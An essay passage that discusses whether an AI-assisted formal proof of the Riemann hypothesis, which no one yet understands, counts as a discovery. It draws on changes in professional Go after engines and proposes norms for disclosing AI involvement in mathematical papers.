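In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After programs overtook people, professionals played better and made more moves that no professional had tried before. For instance, they began to invade the corner at the 3-3 point, three lines from each edge, very early in the game. Teachers had long discouraged this because it gives the opponent a strong wall outside.

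Shin and colleagues used a Go engine to judge move quality, so a player who memorises an engine's opening will score well without understanding it. Shin Jinseo's win over KataGo with a two-stone handicap is better evidence that professionals can do more than repeat memorised openings, although it was only one short match.

### Whether an unexplained truth is a discovery

Those who say yes can point out that mathematicians mostly use theorems through their statements. For example, Eric Bach showed in 1990 that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds, an odd number n is prime if it passes Gary Miller's 1976 primality test for every base up to 2(log n)². For a 100-digit number, that means at most about 106,000 bases. Before November, passing all of them proved that a number was prime only if the hypothesis was true. Alpöge's theorem makes the test an exact check, which people can run without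 knowing anything about theta functions. The practical gain is small, because a test published in 2002 needs no hypothesis. Large parts of number theory depend on the hypothesis in the same way, and the results that need only the version in the Lean files all became unconditional together.

This argument covers only the theorem as stated. In 1967 Christopher Hooley assumed a broader form of the hypothesis to prove that there are infinitely many primes p, like 7, for which the repeating block in the decimal expansion of 1/p is as long as possible. Neither Alpöge's theorem nor Axiom Math's extension covers the zeta functions he needed. Judging whether the proof is likely to extend to them requires understanding why it works, beyond knowing that Lean accepted it.

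The opposing view is that famous problems matter because of what people learn by solving them. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are pretty sure a proof needs new mathematics or a new connection between areas. Most experts already believed the hypothesis was true, so the verdict changed few minds. If they wanted a proof for the new mathematics, they still lack most of what they wanted. An unexplained solution can also drive people away from a subject before they have learned what it has to offer, as in Thurston's experience.

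That harm is a real concern, but it is uncertain whether it happened here. Within ten days of Alpöge's release, several groups were writing expositions and one claimed an extension, so the field does not look abandoned. It is also unclear what he should have done instead. If he had waited until he understood the proof, other mathematicians would have spent that time on a solved problem. He could, however, have released the notes and the shorter version with the code, since his colleagues needed only five days to produce them.

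In an interview with Gizmodo about the unit distance result, a mathematician describes a related disagreement about proofs. Some people think an argument in words is valid only because it explains why a formal proof exists, while others think it contains something no formal proof captures. If the first group is right, the Lean files already contain everything that makes the Riemann hypothesis a theorem, and an exposition only makes them easier to read, though it would still matter whether anyone can read them.

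It seems best to treat the truth and the explanation as two results. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as a discovery because the result is true, new and wanted, and many theorems can use it immediately. Whoever explains the proof will have made another discovery and should get credit for it. Some results may never be explained. The 517-move chess win has been in a table since 2006, and it remains true without an explanation.

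Hexagon, a new server for mathematical preprints, has a rule worth copying for anyone who publishes such results. Quanta reports that a person must take responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it the contributor understands. Rubinstein's numbered list of thirteen unproved hypotheses is even more useful, because other mathematicians can see from it exactly which parts of the argument nobody has yet explained.
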